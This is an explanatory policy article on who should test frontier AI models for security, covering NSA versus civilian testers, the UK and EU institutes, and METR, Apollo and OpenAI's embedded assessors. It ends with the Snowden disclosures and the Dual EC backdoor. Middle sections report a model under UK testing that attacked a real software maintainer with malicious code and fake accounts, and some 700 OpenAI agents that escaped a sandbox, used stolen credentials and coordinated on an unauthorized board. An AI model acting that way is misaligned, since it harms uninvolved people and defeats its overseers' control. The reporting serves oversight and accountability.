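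Earlier in the year Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would make the NIST center permanent and have it write voluntary testing standards. Her principles go much further, but they have no bill text, and her staff have not settled how the government would enforce them. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, is working on his own AI bill without her.

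None of these proposals would create the independent authority that the Brennan Center has in mind. The House Science Committee's bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the Commerce Department's AI center, but the center would stay in the department. The FRONTIER Act would give its strongest power to the secretary personally, whom the president can fire. Cantwell's principles don't specify which government office would do the testing.

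### Britain, the European Union and Germany

Germany has followed the example of the UK AI Security Institute, which LawAI considers a success. The institute belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government set it up in 2023 without an act of Parliament. It is not a regulator, so it cannot demand a model or block a release, and it depends on developers to give it access. It has £66 million a year, priority access to computing power and a better pay scale than the rest of the civil service.

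The institute works with the security agencies but isn't part of one. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Britain therefore has a civilian institute lead the testing with advice from intelligence agencies, while Trump's order has the NSA make the decisions with advice from NIST.

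The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that CAISI and the British institute lack. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024 against developers of general-purpose models. Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office is not backed by an intelligence service, because the act leaves national security to the member states. LawAI argues that Germany needs its own institute because the AI Office looks at risks to the European market as a whole, not one country's exposure.

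Germany's National Security Council approved an AI security institute on June 8, 2026, six days after Trump signed his order. For now the institute has no building or statute of its own and draws on staff at the federal cybersecurity office (the BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. A ministry spokesperson said in early August that these staff were already at work. The BSI grew out of a code-making office in Germany's foreign intelligence service and became a separate civilian agency in 1991, a separation that critics of the NSA want the United States to make for AI testing.

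LawAI worries mainly that both agencies in the German arrangement have enforcement powers. The network agency now coordinates German enforcement of the AI Act. If a developer voluntarily showed the institute an unreleased model and the tests went badly, the network agency could in principle pass the results to the European Commission and ask it to act. A developer that foresees this may withhold the model. LawAI suggests that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer. It also proposes making the institute a company owned by the federal government, which could pay more than ordinary public bodies and carry money over between years.

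The worry is plausible, but it remains a prediction, since the German institute is only months old. Britain's experience supports it to some extent, because companies have given a tester without legal powers a good deal of access. They may have cooperated because the tester could not punish them, or because good relations with the British government were useful. If they cooperated for the sake of good relations, they could end access when they no longer needed them, and the legal powers of the EU's AI Office would then matter more.

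### Money, powers and secrets

When Lutnick created CAISI, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that lawmakers now had to give it "sufficient resources and authority". Congress has given it neither, and appropriated at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Staff have left, and the head of NIST has also had to run the center since its last permanent director resigned.

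The budget is the easiest of these problems to fix. Leaders of the committee that oversees NIST want to spend more, and even $100 million a year is very little compared with what the companies spend building models. But the $20 million in the House bill would still give the center only about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget. Hiring is harder to fix, because LawAI cites an industry survey in which pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023, and the House bill's cap on technical experts would limit recruitment even with more funding.

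CAISI also cannot force a developer to cooperate, and Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies that had signed agreements by May. But this is a weakness of current law more than of civilian testing, because the NSA cannot force developers to cooperate either, and Congress could give the compulsory access in Senator Warner's bill to a civilian tester instead.

A civilian tester would not guarantee that the government used such powers with restraint. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, imposed the June restrictions on two of Anthropic's models. According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted because another company had told it of a loophole in the models' safeguards, and it did so before the order's testing process could begin.

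The most serious objection is that CAISI depends on other agencies for classified knowledge. NIST describes CAISI's job as leading *unclassified* evaluations, and its staff must rely on the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies for the rest. If the NSA declined to explain what foreign hackers can already do, CAISI could not judge how much a model would add to their abilities. Outside agencies might also mislead the testers. The Snowden documents suggest that the NSA weakened a cryptographic standard that NIST published.

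The nuclear classifier shows, however, that an agency can condense its secrets into something outsiders can use. Congress could require agencies to lend experts to a civilian tester rather than rely on their goodwill, and the published parts of a test would give outsiders some chance of noticing interference. A civilian center would still be weakest in the areas where the security agencies are strongest, which Cantwell's aide acknowledged by dividing the tests by subject.

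CAISI has a conflict of interest too. NIST also assigns it to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to work toward "U.S. dominance" in international standards. Staff who promote American models have a reason to test them leniently. The conflict is milder than the NSA's, because promoting American standards doesn't require hiding software flaws. But it could affect whether foreign governments believe CAISI when it calls an American model safe and a Chinese one risky. Congress could remove the conflict by giving the promotional work to another office.

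### The British test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, as testers often do, and left it connected to the internet. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the model's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

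The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also described the situation as a test more often, which makes their better behavior harder to interpret.

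People who favor the security agencies see the incident as evidence that civilian laboratories are less secure. A classified network with no connection to the internet would have stopped this attack, and the NSA has such networks. But a civilian tester can borrow such a network or build its own isolated one. Isolation does make tests less realistic, because real attackers have the internet and a model may perform worse without it.

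LawAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also announced serious containment failures in the same few weeks. The NSA's record is no better, as the theft of EternalBlue showed. The British institute disclosed its failure by late August and published its own investigation in October. CAISI has since issued guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US law, argued in August that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough, and called for mandatory incident reporting backed by the ability to investigate. If the same rule covered government testers, the public would not have to rely on each agency's willingness to admit its mistakes.

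## The case for outside assessors, and the case for no gatekeeper

Some critics distrust any testing mandate held by a federal official, whether the head of the NSA or the Commerce Secretary. Some of them want people outside the agencies to examine the models. The rest want nobody to have the power to delay a release, which would leave the decision with the developer.

### Defense research centers as assessors

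In an October 2026 Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA director should no longer both write and judge the standard for covered frontier models. She thinks the lack of any outside check weakens the program's credibility.

Under her proposal, the Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centers as assessors, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. Contractors run these centers, but the centers depend on federal money and exist to do research that neither the government nor private companies can do well alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Liu names centers run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University.

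Liu's precedent is FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. A cloud company that wants federal customers hires an accredited assessor, who checks the service against security controls from a NIST catalog. A federal agency reads the assessor's report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Companies pay their own FedRAMP assessors. Liu's version avoids this because each center's agreement with its sponsoring agency restricts outside work, so the center has no financial stake in whether a model counts as covered. She concedes that an extra step takes time and money, and the government has only 30 days with a model, but she considers this manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts and technical staff.

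Another weakness in the comparison with FedRAMP is that FedRAMP's controls are public, while the NSA's threshold would stay classified under Liu's plan. A cloud company can check its own service against FedRAMP's controls and dispute a bad report. Under Liu's plan, outsiders could not catch mistakes, though the centers might.

The centers are also much less independent of the government than of the developers. Each must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. All four on Liu's list work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Liu counts these relationships as an advantage because the centers already know the agencies and their work. A center would probably report a faulty test, since the government pays it to find faults. It seems less likely to publicly contradict an NSA director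 about a politically awkward model when the Pentagon decides on its next contract. The plan would therefore do more to build trust in the assessors' competence than in their independence.

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists also proposes a new center with a civilian sponsor, the Commerce Department, to identify and reduce AI security risks. But the center would also promote American AI products abroad, so it would share CAISI's conflict of interest.

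Liu's other recommendation is that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. NIST would base the criteria on an organization's function and consult the directors of the NSA and CISA before publishing them. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified, and could cite the criteria if the government turned it down. This recommendation is easy to adopt on its own, because publishing the criteria would not reveal how the NSA tests models.

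### METR and Apollo Research

Private evaluators already test frontier models without a government mandate. The nonprofit METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most of its income comes from donations, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does not take money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its work.

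METR had little power when it first tested frontier models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks readers not to think of GPT-4 or Claude as models that METR had audited. The tests were informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release, and its staff lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

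METR had a much stronger position by the summer of 2026. OpenAI asked it to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organization, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They published the report on August 26 and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

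Their findings changed what the public knew about the attack. Roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, while earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI released its own report the same day, so METR does not deserve all the credit, but the company might have disclosed less without an outside investigation under way.

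METR wants such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies log every incident of this kind and that independent researchers ideally investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings. For now, companies can still choose to investigate themselves.

Apollo Research, a safety lab, specializes in studying whether models deceive the people who train and supervise them. Its earlier work with OpenAI included stress tests of training methods meant to keep models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals.

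### The dismissals at OpenAI

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Less than three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. It also fired Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

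OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies. It gave no specifics and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

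*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 8 by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave a different account. Korbak said he had tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. He also said on social media that the company had told him verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

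Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. He said he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Wang's case was about an executive's email, which she could access for recruiting. The letter says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also denied leaking information for a September article in *The Information* about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model.

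Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a person can break a rule about confidential information while doing valuable safety work, and the letter concedes that the rules were unsettled. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details about former employees. But even if its account is accurate, the episode shows how much an outside evaluator depends on the developer. METR's investigators needed OpenAI employees to explain what they were looking at, and OpenAI alone decided which employees would do so and when they had shared too much. Employees who are unsure what they may share have good reason to tell an assessor less.

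The letter warned that OpenAI might use the firings to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. It asked the company for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

### What the November agreements allow

OpenAI kept working with METR, and on November 16 named it, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first "embedded assessors", whose staff would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules for conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Some of these rules came from the company's earlier list of principles for assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that one principle gave the company time to fix problems before assessors published them.

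Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access.

Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other nonpublic information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

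Apollo's terms are similar. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

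That last rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it weakens interviews, which assessors use to learn about problems that do not appear in the documents. Assessors approached by an employee who is not an approved contact must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

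OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Mowshowitz thinks the program is valuable but breaks Altman's September promise. That seems fair. OpenAI let these organizations in voluntarily, and their right to describe what they could not see is a real improvement on METR's early nondisclosure agreements. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

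The four also differ in independence. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that Goodfire rejected an OpenAI offer to buy it for more than $5 billion.

### Licensing private auditors

Congress could remove the need for the developer's consent. Representative Trahan has said that the federal government "cannot verify every AI model itself, nor should it try". She wants it to accredit private organizations that would work inside the leading labs, check their safety practices and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short. Her FRONTIER Act would do part of this, with audits funded by developers and carried out by auditors certified by CAISI.

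Such a law would make it much harder for a company to expel an auditor after a bad report. It would also make developers the auditors' customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks that created those securities were paying the agencies. An AI auditor known for being strict might lose clients to a more lenient competitor, unless someone other than the developer chose the auditor. Congress could avoid this by collecting a fee from developers and having CAISI assign the auditors.

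METR refuses company money and considers this part of what keeps its research accurate. To become an auditor under the bill, it would have to give up that policy or find another payer. Certification by CAISI would also give the commerce secretary influence over who may audit, which would limit private auditors' independence.

### The argument against a gate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to arbitrary power. After officials told a handful of companies in August that the testing framework would stay secret, he told Semafor that the Trump team was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach, and called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Companies that officials had not briefed might stay out of the program because they knew too little about it.

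The Foundation for American Innovation published *What Should Be Done* (2026) after the government had restricted Anthropic's models and limited the launch of GPT-5.6. *What Should Be Done* argues that the voluntary program had become an involuntary licensing system, and that nobody knew how to get a license. It says the administration itself did not know what safety measures it would require before the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, says that most staff at AI companies lack security clearances, so researchers might not know whether the rules covered the model they were training. He also doubts that intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer.

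These are objections to a gate with secret rules, and not all of them are arguments for having no gate. Ball supports a federal law on frontier models that would override state laws. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, would keep the main testing capacity at CAISI. He suggests that the NSA build a private hacking benchmark and open a portal where anyone could submit a model for scoring. The questions would stay secret, but a developer could learn its score without asking an official for a favor.

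David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, reportedly lobbied against an earlier draft of the order. After Trump signed it, Sacks defended it and argued that it did not create a gatekeeper. He called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. He said the government would not oversee all new models, and that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". He expected the order to apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates.

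Sacks acknowledged the fear that the program could grow into an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He answered that the order forbids a licensing system and that Trump would not allow one. Neither reassurance is worth much, because the June restrictions on Anthropic's models got around the ban within days, and a promise about what Trump would allow is no guide to what the next president would allow.

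Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized the order because it sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for the government's advice on trusted partners. He feared that officials could use these gaps to pick winners. But he also thought the informal approach before the order was open to arbitrary use, so the order might be an improvement. If he is right, opponents of a gate would not keep officials out of release decisions just by removing the formal program.

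Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* develops this point from a different political direction. A chokepoint is a node in a network that others must pass through, such as a payment system or a supply of advanced chips. Whoever controls it can reward friends, punish enemies and set rules. The article argues that the order extends the administration's habit of governing through executive discretion, outside ordinary rulemaking procedures and largely beyond the courts. The order sets no time limit on the trusted partners' early access, so the government and a developer could in principle restrict a model to themselves and those partners indefinitely.

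Leading companies might welcome this. The article suggests that they want protection from anything that might weaken their position, and that "trusted partner" status could provide it while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. One law firm was already advising clients to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of getting the status. According to the article, though, the order may come to nothing, as many of Trump's initiatives have.

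Thierer and the article agree about the danger of discretion, but the article rejects the idea of a free market without regulation. It focuses on who gains power under a given set of rules. On this view, leaving the decision to the developer also allocates power, in favor of the few companies that can build frontier models.

A statute could limit discretion by specifying who decides, by what criteria, and how decisions can be appealed. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to create such a licensing system, but that the system would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. They expect courts to treat it as an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get approval before publishing, which judges can accept if the procedure has enough safeguards. They also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Mark and Scher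 favor restricting dangerous models, and no court has ruled on such a scheme for AI.

### The developer as sole judge

Without a gatekeeper, the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what to do about the result. For example, in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking under its own Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. It also commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards.

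A company that wanted only to sell its product would probably not have announced this, and Anthropic held Mythos back from the public before Trump had signed any order. Developers can be candid and cautious on their own, but they can also change the arrangements that made them so. In August OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The other groups may do the work just as well, but nobody outside the company had a say in the change.

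Opponents of a gate have a stronger argument when they doubt that a check at release would catch the worst problems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test inside OpenAI, and a review tied to the 30 days before a planned release might never have looked at them. The November agreements reach further into development, though they depend on OpenAI's consent. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and Apollo will study how models behave when the company uses them internally.

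## What the Snowden disclosures revealed, and what changed

Much of the distrust of the NSA goes back to 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, gave journalists thousands of its classified documents. The journalists' articles described secret surveillance of phone calls and emails and, from September, a program to weaken commercial encryption. That program extended to NIST, the civilian laboratory that many critics of the NSA now want to test frontier models.

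### Phone records, PRISM and a false answer

The Guardian's first article, on June 5, 2013, revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, including calls within the United States. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency with members from both parties, read classified files and watched a demonstration at the NSA. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the program worked. Phone companies sent new records every day to the NSA, which kept them for five years. Before an analyst could search for a phone number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with that one, every number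 in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If each phone had been in contact with 100 others, one search could have reached about a million phones.

The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

PRISM, which newspapers revealed a day later, collected the content of messages. Under Section 702, the surveillance law that lapsed in June 2026, the government made US internet companies hand over the communications of targeted foreigners abroad. It also collected messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners.

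Less than three months before the leak, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly," according to the U.S. Senate transcript. MPR News' *Senate critic says intelligence chief contradicted himself* (2013) reports that Wyden had told Clapper's office a day earlier that he would ask this.

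Clapper gave two explanations for his answer after the leak. He told NBC News that it was the "least untruthful" one possible, HuffPost reported. In a June 21 letter to the committee's chairman, Clapper (2013) called the answer "clearly erroneous", apologized, and said he had been thinking of Section 702 and simply hadn't thought of Section 215. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because he would have needed to have the true answer in mind to choose the least untruthful one. A "yes" would have disclosed a classified program, but he could have declined to answer in public.

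Clapper's staff admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but nobody corrected the public record until the leak. FAS's *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee* points out that the committee also let the statement stand. Members could learn about the program in classified briefings, but secrecy rules kept them from telling voters that the testimony was wrong.

The problem continued after the program became public. On June 24, 2013, Senators Wyden and Udall complained to the NSA's director that the agency's new fact sheet misdescribed how the government interpreted Section 702. *Wyden Udall Letter on NSA Fact Sheet Inaccuracy* (Wyden and Udall, 2013) gave no public details of the error.

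### What the oversight board and the courts found

The oversight board concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 did not authorize the phone program. The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. The government called them all "relevant", which the board thought left the word without any limit. The law covered records that a company already had, but the phone companies had to supply new ones daily. The law also gave powers only to the FBI, not the NSA.

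The board also examined whether the program worked. In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, had told Congress that the agency's surveillance programs had helped stop more than 50 terrorist plots. The board, which had access to the classified files, found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The program mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

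In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York also concluded, in *ACLU et al v Clapper*, that the program went beyond what Congress had authorized. Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for a unanimous panel, called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). The judges did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and they left the lower court to consider whether to stop it (Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015).

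Within weeks, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on June 2, 2015. It ended bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could still get the records connected to a particular phone number, but only with approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that supervises such surveillance. The act also directed the court to appoint outside lawyers in cases that raised new legal questions, as the board had recommended, and required the government to publish the court's most important opinions where possible.

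In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the narrower program since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no authority to hold. It shut the program down the next year.

The last major ruling came in September 2020, in the case of four Somali immigrants convicted by a jury of sending money to a militant group. One of them, Basaaly Moalin, was the suspect whom the phone records had helped to identify. EPIC's *Appeals Court* (2020) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, found that the program had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and was likely unconstitutional. Setzer's *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules* (2020) explains that the court nevertheless upheld the convictions, finding that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The court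 added that the classified record did not support any public impression officials had given that the phone records were important to the case.

### A generator with a hidden key

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot guess. Computers usually get them from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate everything it produces afterwards, including secret keys.

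Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a random number generator designed by the NSA and published as a standard by NIST in 2006. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains how it works. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a rule for adding two of its points to get another. Adding s copies of P together gives a point written sP. A computer can find sP from s almost instantly, but no known method can recover s from sP in a practical amount of time.

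The generator's internal state is a secret number s. Writing x( ) for the horizontal coordinate of a point, each round consists of two calculations:

new state: s₁ = x(s₀P)

output: r₁ = x(s₁Q)

The generator drops the first 16 bits of r₁ and releases the rest. The next round starts from s₁, so the next state is s₂ = x(s₁P).

The danger is that the person who chose P and Q may know a secret number d for which P = dQ. Suppose such a person sees one output, which is easy because many protocols send some random numbers in the open when a connection starts. There are only 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, so a computer can try them all and recover the point s₁Q. Multiplying that point by d gives

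d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

and the horizontal coordinate of s₁P is the next state, s₂. From there the attacker can predict the keys that protect the rest of the connection. Everyone else sees two ordinary-looking points and cannot work out d.

Nobody has published d for the standard points. To test the attack, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers replaced those points with their own, for which they knew d, in commercial software that secures web connections. Using a small computing cluster, they broke one RSA Security product in under three seconds. Breaking Microsoft's software took between one hour and just over three hours.

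### How the NSA's points became a NIST standard

The generator first went to X9, an industry committee that writes standards for financial services, and NIST based its own standard on the committee's work. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, another participant, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key", which would let whoever held the private key easily calculate d. He wrote that Q could have been generated in a way that avoided this, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

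By 2005, members of the committee knew that a back door was possible. According to Kelsey, the NSA said that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that devices already using them needed certification. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised against doing so and would not certify products that used them.

In 2006 outside cryptographers reported another fault, a slight bias in the output that made some values appear too often. Releasing fewer bits in each round would have fixed the bias and, as people realized later, closed the back door as well. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard that June without it.

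Under the 2006 version of the standard, a program could mix in fresh data between requests for random numbers, which often defeated an attack through the back door. NIST's March 2007 revision added a step that let the attack work again. NIST said the step was meant to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the internal state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to do that.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the back door publicly in August 2007. Most cryptographers assumed nobody would use Dual EC after that. NIST kept it, saying it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. Between July 2008 and March 2014, NIST issued 73 certificates for products containing Dual EC, according to Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2014).

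In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos in the Snowden documents appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC, a random number generator. Three months later Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in the company's software. RSA denied knowingly using a flawed generator.

The evidence against the NSA is strong but circumstantial, since the agency has never admitted to having the secret number. Richard George, technical director of its defensive arm until 2011, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different points. His account does not explain why certified products had to use the NSA's points, or why the agency told Johnson not to discuss an alternative.

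Other attackers can also exploit a back door. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had planted unauthorized code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own Q, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced that Q with another. The intruder could then have decrypted the traffic of Juniper's customers.

### NIST's review of its dealings with the NSA

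Within days of the September 2013 reports, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. About 70 government vendors were using it at the time, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014), though many of their products also offered other generators. In April 2014, NIST removed it from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014). The final version, published in June 2015, omitted Dual EC and kept the other three generators.

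NIST also asked its outside advisers to examine what had gone wrong, and they brought in a panel of seven experts, whose reports appear in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a back door. He blamed NIST for deferring to the NSA instead of exercising its own judgment. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when it adopted the standard, and its staff were working on many projects at once. A NIST employee told the panel that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to publish an algorithm that could have one.

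The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST describes this consultation as a way to coordinate and avoid conflicting standards. A 1989 agreement between the two agencies went further, and Felten thought it could have been read as giving the NSA a veto. The agencies replaced it in 2010. The advisers accepted that NIST should keep seeking the NSA's advice, but said it must be able to assess and reject that advice. They recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, ask Congress to change the consultation requirement where it got in the way, and hold open competitions to choose new algorithms. NIST told the panel that it would now credit the NSA's contributions in its standards, and NIST (2015) reported on the other recommendations the following February.

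Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer on the panel, thought the practical harm might be small because few people had used Dual EC. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* quotes him as calling the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable". Other standards NIST had written with the NSA now needed review too.

The NSA has also improved civilian standards in secret. In the 1970s it suggested changes to the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard without explaining them, and many people suspected sabotage. Years later, academic cryptographers discovered a new kind of attack and found that the changes protected against it. But the NSA had also favored the standard's unusually short key, which made it easier to break. Outsiders at the time could not tell which of the agency's suggestions made the standard more secure.

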